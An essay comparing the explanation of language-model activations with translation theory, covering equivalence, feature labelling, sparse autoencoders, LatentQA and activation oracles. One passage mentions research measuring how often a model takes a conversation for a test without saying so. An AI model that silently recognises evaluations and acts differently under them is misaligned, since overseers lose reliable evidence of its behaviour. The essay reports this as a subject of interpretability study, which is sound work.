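# What translation theory implies for putting AI model internals into human concepts

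## In what sense is explaining a model's internals a translation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, takes in and produces readable text, but the steps in between are arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to state in ordinary words what those numbers stand for, and many of them call this translation. Translators and linguists have argued since antiquity about when a text in one language has the same meaning as a text in another, and about who can judge. How much of that argument applies to AI models depends on how closely explaining a model's internals resembles translating a text.

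### One prompt, followed through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. The explanatory essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* describes each layer as adding to the list at each position without overwriting anything. Attention layers move information between positions, so something computed at "Dallas" can reach the final "is". Other layers work on one position at a time. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, and "Austin" gets the highest probability.

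Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though a model could also have memorised the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to find out which the model did. Single neurons are poor units for this because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activations using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment, and named the features by reading the passages of text that activate them. On this prompt, the "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to push the output towards "Austin". The model also used some shortcut reasoning in parallel. The team got satisfying insight on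 only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their short labels as very rough.

"Texas" is here a rendering, a statement in human words of what some part of the model's state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on biological minds, separates the vehicle (the thing inside the system that does the representing) from the content (the thing outside that it stands for). On this account, contents are whatever the system selectively tracks and uses to produce its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model uses its features in this way. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. Suppressing the features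 would have changed nothing if they had merely accompanied talk of Texas, with nothing later in the network depending on them.

The essay also points out that interpretability papers use "feature" for both vehicle and content, sometimes on the same page. A rendering gives the content without describing the vehicle, much as translators of prose keep a sentence's meaning and drop its sounds and spelling.

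### Which kind of translation?

The linguist Roman Jakobson, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), distinguished three ways of interpreting a verbal sign. Intralingual translation rewords it in the same language, as when "bachelor" becomes "unmarried man". Interlingual translation, which Jakobson also called translation proper, interprets it in another language. Even plain words can lack an exact equivalent. English "cheese" is not quite Russian *syr*, because cottage cheese is a cheese but not a *syr*. Intersemiotic translation, or transmutation, interprets verbal signs in a nonverbal system, as when a story becomes a dance or a film.

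Of Jakobson's three kinds of translation, putting activations into words is closest to the third, intersemiotic translation, but it runs in the opposite direction. Jakobson's definition starts from words and ends in something nonverbal, whereas interpretability starts from something nonverbal and ends in words, much like describing a painting over the telephone. The other two kinds fit less well. Rewording stays within one language, and activations are not English. Translation proper requires two languages, so it applies only if a layer's activations count as a language. One could say that the model itself performs intersemiotic translation when it converts a prompt into numbers, and that the researcher tries to reverse it, though even this assumes that activations are signs.

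Another part of Jakobson's essay explains why the comparison is still tempting. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he held that the meaning of any linguistic sign is its translation into another sign. If that were also true of activations, putting one into words would be the same as finding out what it means.

On a rival account, explaining a model's internals is a kind of rewording. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a network's behaviour already has an explanation, however long and complicated, and that added complexity makes a phenomenon harder to understand but never less explainable. Interpretation then turns one explanation into a more understandable one. This account is attractive in practice because anyone able to follow the long version could check the short one against it. The Dallas case suggests a limit to the idea. A full record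 of the arithmetic would explain why "Austin" came out, but the word "Texas" would appear nowhere in it. Somebody has to supply that word, and the arithmetic alone does not settle whether it is the right one.

### Who calls it translation, and how seriously

Some researchers use the term "translation" loosely. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Been Kim, then at Google Brain, called her method a "translator for humans". A doctor who wants to know whether fused glands affect a model's diagnoses collects about twenty pictures of them, and the method returns a number between zero and one that estimates how much the concept raises the probability of a cancer diagnosis. Because the doctor supplies the concept, this is more like searching a foreign book for a word one already knows than translating the book.

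*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, calling whole paragraphs of text "translations". A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, write that the "central challenge" of interpretability is to translate a network's internal concepts into human ones, or the reverse, faithfully and robustly. They add that nobody precisely understands what human concepts are. Their own approach starts from ordinary conversation. When Alice and Bob both hear that a fox jumped, each updates a private picture of the world. The two pictures may have quite different internal parts, but Alice and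 Bob mostly agree on what the sentence meant, so some of those parts must correspond. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, so there must be few candidates for what a word can mean.

To show what such a correspondence could look like, Wentworth and Lorell ran one clustering algorithm twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the two runs had found nearly the same groups. But both runs used the same four measurements of the same flowers, and a person and a language model start with much less in common. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that cluster labels are not nearly rich enough to serve as the meanings of most words.

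The most committed version makes translation part of the definition. For Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a function *m* is interpretable to a user, whose own reasoning is a function *h*, through a translation τ, if for every input *x*

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)).

Running the model and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and reasoning from the translation oneself. In one example, a function that sorts digits into odd and even receives the features (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates as "even". A person given the translated features, "not a one, not red", also concludes "even". The translation must also be sound, which means that a word and its translation refer to the same objects, so "red" may become the Latin *rubrum* but not *unum* ("one").

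Interpretability in this sense is a matter of degree, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others, and it is always relative to a particular user. Nobody can check agreement on every possible input, since even a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so Barbiero and colleagues check it on a small set of concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds a condition on single words. If a model uses the symbol "size", enlarging an apple must raise its score for size, as it would a person's. This works best where the user can reach the answer unaided, as with parity. For most of what a language model computes at its middle layers, nobody has an *h* to compare with.

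In *Position*, a workshop paper, Ayonrinde (2025) calls interpretability a two-way communication problem. Ayonrinde argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to its recipient, and effectively communicated, and that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. The recipient may also have to learn from the model, including new concepts. This differs from ordinary translation, which brings the text to readers and leaves their language largely unchanged.

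### Where the comparison strains

Set side by side, the roles line up like this:

| Role | Translating a book | Rendering an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A text that somebody wrote | A list of numbers at one layer and one position |
| Target language | Another human language | Ordinary words, usually English |
| Translator | A person who knows both languages | A researcher naming features, or a language model trained to write descriptions |
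| Reader | Someone who cannot read the original | Someone who wants to know what the model is computing |
| Judge | Anyone who reads both languages | Nobody |

Jakobson described translation between languages as a kind of reported speech, in which the translator receives a message and passes it on. Unlike that message, an activation is not addressed to anyone. Later layers take it as input, but no sender chose its numbers to convey something to a recipient. This difference matters when the translator needs more information. Jakobson's example is the English sentence "I hired a worker", which a Russian translator cannot put accurately without knowing whether the worker was a man or a woman. The translator can ask the speaker. A researcher who is unsure how to render an activation can ask the model, but the reply is another output, produced by a different computation from the one in doubt,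 so what the later layers do with the activation is better evidence.

No community speaks in activations, so they have no history of shared use to fix their meaning. English speakers fix the meaning of "cheese" by using the word and correcting each other. Jakobson argued that pointing alone could not fix it, because a finger aimed at a piece of camembert might mean that piece, camembert, cheese in general or food. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of chess players, who arrived at terms such as "fork" and "pin" through shared games and many rounds of discussion.

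Agreement among networks is a possible substitute for a community of speakers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that sufficiently large networks all arrive at the same concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite as machines outgrow human abilities, though they assume, without trying to prove it, that human and machine concepts already differ. Even if the hypothesis held, networks with matching concepts would not be a community of speakers, because they don't correct each other's usage.

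The translator here is often a copy of the author. Both halves of the system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built start out as copies of the model whose activations they are to describe. Even a copy has to learn from examples how to read those activations. When the team gave a copy without this training a middle-layer activation in the place where it normally receives a word, it produced nonsense, because it had never received one there. A copy is also less independent of the author than a human translator is. It is likely to share the author's blind spots, which a human translator can notice.

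The last strain on the analogy works in the researchers' favour, because they routinely change a model's internals and see how its output changes. Nobody can change a sentence in the second chapter of a novel and have the author write the third chapter again. Lindsey and colleagues returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they swapped in features for places that were not American states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, which suggests that those features fit less naturally into this mechanism. Such experiments show that a part of the model has the effect its label predicts, but they do not show that only that label fits. "Texas" and "the state whose capital is Austin" predict the same result here, and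 it would take other prompts to tell the two labels apart.

### The missing bilingual judge

When two people disagree about a translation from Japanese into English, they can ask someone who reads both languages. That person understands each text independently of the other, and so can judge whether they match. Nobody can do this for an activation and its explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, notes that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate.

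Researchers can print out every number in a model they own. Hewitt and colleagues observe that this complete record is, in a sense, an exact program of the network's behaviour, but that nobody thinks having it amounts to understanding the network. Similarly, a person can copy a page in an unknown script without error and still be unable to read it.

Someone who has the prompt can check a rendering more easily, up to a point. If the rendering includes the claim that the text mentions a rabbit, they can look at the text. But an activation is interesting largely for what the model has added to the text, such as an inference, a plan or a suspicion, and the prompt is much less help in checking that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they tried to measure how often a model takes a conversation for a test without writing that it does. They had no true answers to compare their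 measurements with, because no one can observe what a model believes, if "believes" is the right word.

A judge would also need to understand the target side well, and Wentworth and Lorell's admission about human concepts applies here. The lack of a theory does little harm in ordinary translation, because two bilingual readers can agree that a sentence is well translated without being able to define meaning. They have both spent years using the two languages with other speakers, but nobody has had that kind of practice with activations.

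## What do translation theorists mean by equivalence?

When two bilingual readers approve a translation, they agree that it has the same value as the original in some respect that matters to them. Translation theorists call this relation equivalence. In the 1960s and 1970s many linguists used it to define translation, and in the 1980s others tried to abandon the concept. They disagreed about what the two texts must share (wording, subject matter or effect on the reader) and about whether a match exists before a translator makes one. Anyone who offers an English paragraph as the translation of an activation has, usually without noticing, taken a position on both questions.

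### Sheep, mutton and *mouton*

The case against equivalence came first and started from an example by the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. French speakers use *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English speakers call the animal "sheep" and the meat "mutton". In his *Cours de linguistique générale* (1916), Saussure held that *mouton* and "sheep" can have the same signification but not the same value. *Equivalence Defines Translation* (Pym, 1992) explains the difference with a chess knight. The knight's value is its capacity to make any move the rules allow, and its signification is the meaning of one particular move. Likewise, a word's value is the range of meaning that neighbouring words don't cover. Since every language divides up its vocabulary differently, no word in one language should have exactly the same value as a word in another.

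Taken strictly, this argument rules out translation altogether. Yet translators exist and people find their work useful, as the French linguist Georges Mounin pointed out in 1963 (quoted in Pym (1995), *European Translation Studies, une science qui dérange*), so something must be wrong with the argument. Mossop, in *Review of Anthony Pym, Exploring Translation Theories*, summarises the reply from defenders of equivalence. They held that two words need to have the same value only as used at a given point in a text, even if their dictionary entries differ. French *mouton* can mean the meat or the animal, but a translator can write "mutton" at the dinner table and "sheep" in a field, and the other meaning doesn't matter in either case.

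Pym adds that Saussure's example came from a translation. English has both "sheep" and "mutton" because Anglo-Saxon servants carried what they called *sceap* to the tables of Norman masters who called it *moton*. People had to treat the two words as names for one thing before a linguist could compare their values. The story proves less than Pym wants, since Saussure already allows two words to have the same "signification" on a given occasion.

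The objection and the reply apply to different kinds of rendering. Saussure's warning applies in full when a researcher gives a feature one permanent label, like a dictionary entry. A description of one activation on one prompt needs to match only on that occasion.

### Whole messages

The best-known version of the reply is Jakobson's "equivalence in difference", which he called the cardinal problem of language. He argued that translators seldom exchange word for word and instead replace a whole message in one language with a whole message in another. Added words can therefore supply a missing fact, such as the sex of the hired worker. In a language with one form for two brothers and another for more, "She has brothers" can become "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is accurate but draws attention to a distinction the English speaker never thought about. Jakobson made an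 exception for poetry, which he considered untranslatable by definition because its sounds and grammatical forms carry meaning of their own.

The British linguist J. C. Catford tried to quantify the same idea. He defined translation as replacing textual material in one language with equivalent material in another. Chesterman stresses in *Catford revisited* that this is replacement, not transfer, since meaning stays inside each language. Catford (1965) writes in *Translation Shifts* that the replacement is legitimate because both texts have a "relationship to the same substance", which in ordinary translation means that they fit the same situation.

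Catford distinguished formal correspondents from textual equivalents. A formal correspondent holds roughly the same place in the target language as the original item holds in the source language. A textual equivalent is whatever someone observes to be the equivalent of a stretch of text on a particular occasion. In an example from Munday's *Introducing Translation Studies* (2016), the formal correspondent of "belongings" is the Spanish *efectos personales*, but a translator may turn "he searched through my belongings" into *examinó mi bolso* ("he examined my bag"), which makes *bolso* the textual equivalent. Catford called such departures from formal correspondence shifts.

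French articles often lack a consistent English equivalent. In a count of 6,958 French articles in texts with English translations, the definite article (*le*, *la*, *les*) became "the" 64.6 per cent of the time. The partitive *du*, which grammar books pair with "some", was most often left untranslated. Catford concluded that pairing the articles of the two languages might be a mistake.

Such percentages describe what past translators did, but the next translator can't use them to determine whether a particular *le* belongs to the 64.6 per cent. Munday reports other criticisms, including that Catford invented nearly all the examples and never looked beyond single sentences. Catford also conceded that what is functionally relevant in a situation is "a matter of opinion". The definition of a textual equivalent therefore depends on an observer with an informed opinion, and there is no such observer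 for activations.

### The same form or the same effect

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, shifted attention from the two texts to their readers. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) starts from the premise that no translation is exact and that a translator can only look for the closest equivalent, which can be of two kinds.

In formal equivalence, the translator compares the translated message with the original message. The translator translates nouns as nouns, keeps sentences whole, and translates a repeated word the same way each time. The purest form is a gloss translation, a nearly literal version with many footnotes, for students who want to see how the original works. A gloss translation of Paul's letter to the Romans keeps "greet one another with a holy kiss" and explains in a footnote that this was a customary greeting in New Testament times.

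Nida's dynamic equivalence aims to give a translation's readers substantially the same relationship to the message as its first audience had. In J. B. Phillips's English New Testament, for example, Paul's holy kiss becomes "a hearty handshake all around". Nida also defined a dynamic translation as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". "Equivalent" refers to the source message, "natural" refers to the reader's language, and "closest" connects the two. A translation meets this standard if someone at home in both languages and cultures can justifiably say, "That is just the way we would say it."

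Nida thought neither kind of equivalence was right for every text. A reader of Plato may want a key term translated as the same English word each time, to follow the argument. People who have never seen snow may be better served by "white as egret feathers" than by "white as snow", if that is how they describe anything very white. The choice depends on the message, the translator's purpose and the audience, so there will always be several valid answers to whether a translation is good. A dynamically equivalent translation must still reflect the meaning and intent of the source, not just loosely resemble it.

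Aiming for the same effect is difficult because the translator has to know what the original effect was. Nida admits that translators are not always sure how the first audience responded, or was supposed to respond. Peter Newmark, a British theorist, went further and called success in reproducing the effect "illusory". As Munday explains Newmark's point, no translator can hope to affect a modern reader of Homer the way the poems affected listeners in ancient Greece.

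In some passages, a translator can achieve the same effect only by changing the facts. In many parts of West Africa, people clear the path a chief will walk on, and throwing a branch onto it is a grievous insult, so readers there are shocked when the disciples spread branches in front of Jesus. A translator who cared only about effect would have the disciples sweep the road. Nida, the leading advocate of equivalent effect, recommends keeping the branches and adding a footnote. He thus keeps the facts when a text reports what happened, and a rendering of an activation is also a report of what happened.

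### Five kinds and two directions

By the late 1970s there were so many kinds of equivalence that the Swiss scholar Werner Koller sorted them into five. *Koller's Äquivalenz* (Pym, 1997) goes through the list, which is easiest to understand with one of Newmark's examples. On a gate where the French write *chien méchant*, English speakers write "Beware of the dog!", though a translator could have written "Bad dog!"

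| Koller's type | What the two texts share | "Bad dog!" for *chien méchant* |
|---|---|---|
| Denotative | The things in the world that they are about | Passable: there is a dog, and something is wrong with it |
| Connotative | The associations of the chosen wording | Fails: it sounds like an owner scolding a pet |
| Text-normative | The conventions of that kind of text | Fails: English gate signs don't look like this |
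| Pragmatic | Suitability for the reader who receives it | Fails: a visitor may not realise that it is a warning |
| Formal | The shape and style of the original | Good: two words, a noun and an adjective |

Koller said the translator has to decide which of the five types of equivalence matters most for each text. Pym objects that Koller gave no theoretical reason for having five types and very little guidance on how to rank them. Both objections are fair, but the list does show that calling two texts equivalent is incomplete unless we specify in what respect. "Bad dog!", for example, is equivalent to *chien méchant* in one respect but a very poor match in another.

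Pym made a different distinction, between matches that translators find and matches that they make. In *Natural and directional equivalence in theories of translation* (2007), Pym calls a match natural if theorists take it to exist before anyone translates. Mossop retells the stock example of translating the road sign "Slow" into French. The translator asks what word makes drivers slow down in France, and the answer is *ralentir*, which is already on French road signs. Translating *ralentir* back into English would give "Slow".

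A directional match, by contrast, results from a translator's decision. Rendering "Eton" as *englische Eliteschule* ("English elite school") in a German text is sensible, but hardly anyone translating the German phrase into English would choose "Eton". Theories of directional equivalence usually offer the translator two opposed methods, one more literal and one freer. Nida's pair is an example, as are much older ones from Cicero and Schleiermacher. Because a directional match may not work in reverse, translating a text back into its original language is a less straightforward test than it looks.

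Pym suspects that most natural equivalents are directional ones whose history people have forgotten. For example, committees set many pairs of technical terms, and English "Friday" matches Spanish *viernes* because the seven-day week spread from the Middle East to speakers of both languages. Mossop doubts that any such history lies behind "water" and *agua*. This seems right, since speakers of both languages had water and needed a word for it, regardless of whom they traded with. So natural equivalence is most plausible where two communities have dealt separately with the same thing. Whether a model and its human readers have done so is an open question, and we have nowhere to look up the answer.

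### The case against the concept, and Pym's defence

The translation scholar Mary Snell-Hornby wanted to drop equivalence as a basic concept. She had counted 58 types of it in German writing on translation, and wrote in 1988 that the term "presents an illusion of symmetry between languages", a symmetry that hardly exists beyond vague approximations. The concept might still be adequate for technical terminology.

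Pym answers that a word with 58 meanings can hardly present the single illusion that languages are symmetrical, and that none of the linguists Koller cites had assumed they were. Koller had treated equivalence as a matter of how language is used and left the comparison of whole languages to others. Nida's dynamic equivalence makes sense only if languages are not symmetrical. Pym's reply rebuts the charge of symmetry, but the charge of vagueness is harder to rebut, at least for anyone who uses the word without saying in what respect things are equivalent.

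Gideon Toury, an Israeli scholar, kept the term "equivalence" but used it to describe translations rather than judge them. He began with the texts that a culture accepts as translations, then asked how they relate to their originals. He called that relation, whatever it was, the equivalence of that time and place. In the research that follows from this, as Rabadán Álvarez (2022) describes it in *Equivalence*, scholars compare translations with their originals, look for regularities in what translators did, and call these regularities norms. The approach suits historians because medieval translators turned treatises into poems and sermons into plays, and a stricter definition would exclude those works.

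In Toury's usage, a bad translation has equivalence just as a good one does. Mossop complains that "equivalent" then stops meaning "of equal value" and becomes another word for "translation". If interpretability researchers adopted this usage, any description they currently accept would be equivalent to its activation, so the term would reflect their habits and give no information about the model.

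Reiß and Vermeer rejected equivalence as the general standard. In their theory, published in German in 1984, they judge a translation by how well it serves its *skopos*, the Greek word for an aim or purpose. Vermeer, in *Starting to Unask What Translatology Is About*, ranks the purpose and the intended readers above the wording of the source, and treats the translator as an expert who is free to choose a method and responsible for the choice. Equal function is required only when the translation is meant to do what the original did, which is often not the case. In an example from Nida, a San Blas storyteller only wants to amuse the audience, while the ethnographer who translates the story may want to show readers something about San Blas personality. Jokes that aren't funny in the ethnographer's version need not count against it.

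Much professional translation works this way, which explains why two very different versions of a text can both be good. But a client might want a distortion, so Christiane Nord, a later member of the same school, added a principle of loyalty. As Rabadán Álvarez explains it, translators are morally responsible for respecting what the author intended to communicate. This principle does not carry over to activations, because no author meant anything by them. The limits on rendering an activation for a purpose have to come from what the activation represents and what the model does with it.

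Pym defends equivalence as a belief that readers hold, rather than a fact about two texts. Readers who pick up a translation believe that it stands for the original, and without this belief nobody would pay for translations or rely on them. Pym compares equivalence to the value of money, and borrows Marx's example of twenty yards of linen being worth one coat. The rate may be fifteen yards next week, because it depends on what buyer and seller accept when they meet, not on the nature of linen or coats. In this sense equivalence is a fiction, but translators have to produce it, and trade between languages depends on it.

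The belief also helps theorists distinguish translations from other texts based on an earlier one. Nobody expects a summary, a parody or a sequel to be equivalent to its source. Pym points out that the critics of equivalence offered no other way to make this distinction.

This is a convincing account of how people treat translations, but it gives no reason to think they are right to treat them that way. By 2007 Pym was arguing that the same idea had undone the older theories, because readers can believe a translation is equivalent without any support in the text. With books, that belief is at least open to correction, since a bilingual reader may complain. Readers can come to trust a well-written description of an activation in the same way, and go on trusting it indefinitely, whether or not it is true.

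### One activation, three renderings

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of standard. A bank uses a language model to answer messages. A customer writes that her mother is in hospital, that she has her mother's password, and that she needs £4,000 moved from her mother's account to her own today. Suppose we knew exactly what the activation at the last position before the model's reply represents, which nobody knows for a real model. It is the sum of a strong component for requests to transfer money, a weaker one for people acting on behalf of a relative, and a faint one for pretexts, meaning stories that people tell to get round a rule. The later layers process this activation, and the model politely refuses.

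A translator who follows the form writes a gloss such as "Money transfer (strong); acting for a relative (medium); pretext (faint)." This is a claim about what the activation is made of. It is false if one of the labels is wrong, for instance if the "pretext" component responds to every excuse, including honest ones, or if the activation does not really divide into these parts. The gloss may also be entirely true and still give the reader no idea of what the model is about to do. The most literal Bible translations have the same defect, because they account for every word but leave the reader unable to understand the sentence.

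A translator who aims at the same effect first has to decide who the original audience was. The best candidates are the model's later layers, since they receive the activation. The translator then wants a text that makes a human reader respond as those layers do. The text might be "Someone may be after her mother's savings. Don't send the money, but be kind about it." A bank clerk who read this would write much the same reply as the model. The translator claims only that the responses are alike, and researchers can check this more easily than translators of Homer can, because they can run the model and read its answer.

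But an inaccurate translation can easily produce a similar response. "She has not passed the security check" would also make the clerk refuse politely, although nothing in the activation concerns a security check. The natural wording presents a faint component as the main point, so the clerk now thinks that the model strongly suspects a theft.

Rendering by purpose requires a client. Say the bank's fraud team wants to know whether the model registered possible fraud before it replied. The rendering is "Possible fraud registered: yes." It can leave out the hospital and the transfer because the team did not ask about them. But it misleads the team if they would not count so faint a signal as "registered", since "yes" does not show how faint the signal was. The problem is worse if the client is the bank's press office and wants a rendering that reassures customers. "The model wanted to help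 her" might serve that purpose perfectly even if it were false, so judging a rendering by its purpose keeps it honest only when the client needs the truth.

The three renderings differ most clearly if one detail changes. Suppose researchers remove the pretext component and the model still refuses, because it refuses every transfer out of another person's account. The gloss is still correct, because the component was there and the gloss didn't describe its effect. The second rendering still leads the clerk to give the right reply, but for a reason that played no part in the model's refusal. The fraud team's "yes" is still true too, but a colleague who handles complaints could find it in the file, mistake it for the reason for the refusal, and tell the customer that the bank turned her down on suspicion of fraud.

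## How are activations put into words, and what counts as a match?

The translators in the invented bank case could choose a standard because we stipulated what the activation represents. With real models, researchers have to compare things they can measure, such as predictions, answers or reconstructed activations. Whatever a method compares becomes its working definition of equivalence, because researchers keep the renderings that score well.

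### Messages that lead to the same belief

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) contains such a definition, for a simpler problem than putting activations into words. Andreas and colleagues studied artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other must cross an intersection. The cars might be reporting their exact coordinates or only announcing when they enter and leave, and nobody can tell which from the numbers. The researchers called this kind of code "neuralese" and noted that it has no bilingual speakers and no translated texts to learn from.

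They did have records of people playing the same games in English. The obvious method would be to pair each neuralese message with whatever people most often say in the same situation, but people's most common phrase may be uninformative, or may belong to a different strategy. Andreas and colleagues instead defined a message's meaning as what a listener would conclude from it. A listener who has seen *x*_b and receives message *z* can assign a probability to each situation *x*_a that the speaker might be in. Call this set of probabilities the belief β(*z*, *x*_b). The mismatch between a message *z* and a proposed translation *z*′ is then

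*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[ D_KL( β(*z*, *x*_b) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*_b) ) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. E is an average that gives most weight to situations where speakers are likely to use both messages. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

The alternative was to match what listeners do, much as Nida's dynamic equivalence matches how readers respond. Andreas and colleagues rejected it because of an example with three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. To get the right lever pulled, a translator must render "hexagon"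 as "few", which is false. Rendering it as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but the listener may then pull the wrong lever.

Andreas and colleagues chose accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose. In a simplified game with one message, a rational listener and rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with a mismatch of at most *D* loses at most √(2*D*) of the expected reward. For example, a mismatch of 0.02 loses at most 0.2.

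The method worked best in games where the speaker only had to pick out a colour or a bird. In the driving game, a simulated human listener received a translated message and chose which of two situations it came from. The listener was right 57 per cent of the time with the method's translations, 50 per cent with random translations, 45 per cent with the method based on common phrases, and 77 per cent with messages that people had written. So most of the content was hard to recover, even though the definition of a match was clear and researchers knew the speaker's true situation.

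This standard is natural in Pym's sense, because it assumes that the two languages describe one world and that matches exist before anyone translates. If some people play the agents' strategy, the method can find their phrases even when those phrases are rare. Where the vocabularies differ, the match becomes directional. "Hexagon" translates to "many", but "many" also covers another shape, so a second translator might not get back to "hexagon".

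The definition is hard to apply to activations because it requires a listener. If we treat the model's later layers as the listener, as in the bank case, their "conclusion" is another activation, which also has to be translated.

### Labels that predict activity

The most widely used way to name a model's parts is to look at when each part is active, without involving a listener. This usually starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are one kind of "feature". As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training rewards an SAE only for rebuilding activations from few directions, whether or not anyone can understand them. People or models have to name the directions afterwards.

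Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label single neurons automatically. GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activity on each word, and wrote a label. Given only that label and new text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on each word. The team scored the label by how closely the predicted activity matched the real activity. Other researchers later applied the procedure to SAE directions.

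Suppose the label is "places in Texas" and the new text is "We drove from Houston to Boston." Someone who has only the label will predict high activity at "Houston" and none at "Boston". If the neuron is active at both, the label scores worse than "American cities" would have.

OpenAI published labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and OpenAI found that GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activity on them. Researchers have since trained models specifically to write labels and to predict activity, and they often generate several labels and keep the one with the highest score. Another test takes less compute because it skips the word-by-word prediction. A judge model receives the label and a mixed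 set of passages, and must pick out the ones that activate the feature.

All these scores test whether the label and the feature pick out the same pieces of text. This standard resembles Koller's denotative equivalence, in which two texts are about the same things. It is a natural standard because the feature is active on certain passages before anyone looks for a label, and a good label identifies those passages. But Lin and Chanin (2026), writing for Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with automatic labels, point out that the result also depends on the wording of the request and the data shown to the labelling model.

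A label can pass this test without describing what the feature does in the model. "Cowboys" may predict the activity of a "Texas" feature well because the two words tend to occur in the same passages. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore separates two claims that someone might make with a label. The first is that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. The second is that the model uses the neuron to handle the concept. Testing the second claim requires an intervention like those on the Dallas prompt.

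Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Some SAE features were far more active when one particular name was the answer, so each of them would be easy to label. Removing one such feature weakened the model's preference for that name, as you would expect from its label. Yet when Munigety removed fifteen of them together, the model still chose the right name in 98 per cent of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the least effect on the output. This is one task in one small model, but it shows that a label's score for predicting activity can't replace evidence about the feature's role.

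### Answers that researchers already know

A feature's label has to cover every occasion on which the feature is active. Researchers often want to know something narrower, such as whether the model represented a particular customer as a fraudster at a particular moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers several tools for describing single activations. The logit lens, among the simplest, applies the model's own final step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which next words are already likely at that layer. It can only produce single tokens. Patchscopes, also in the survey, insert the activation into a prompt for a copy of the model, without further training, and have the copy describe it.

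Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) went further in *LatentQA* and trained a decoder model to answer open-ended questions about activations. This required activations paired with correct answers, which nobody had, so they built the pairs from instructions they chose themselves. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, recorded its activations during the conversation that followed, and had a language model write questions and answers based on the instruction. This produced 16,732 training examples. In some of them, they withheld the activations of the instruction itself, so the decoder had to infer the instruction from the activations of the rest of the conversation.

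The published version of *LatentQA* fairly calls this dataset "pseudo-labeled". The answers are correct about the conversation because the researchers wrote the instruction, but the researchers are assuming that a given activation contains the fact being asked about. If it doesn't, training teaches the decoder to guess.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied material, hoping that they would learn to answer questions unlike any they had practised on. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it is to describe. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's layer 1, the researchers change the list of numbers *h* at each placeholder to

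*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the activation to be described and ‖ ‖ means the length of a list, treated as an arrow in space. The formula keeps the direction of *v* and gives it the same length as *h*, so the oracle receives activations from different layers at a size it is used to.

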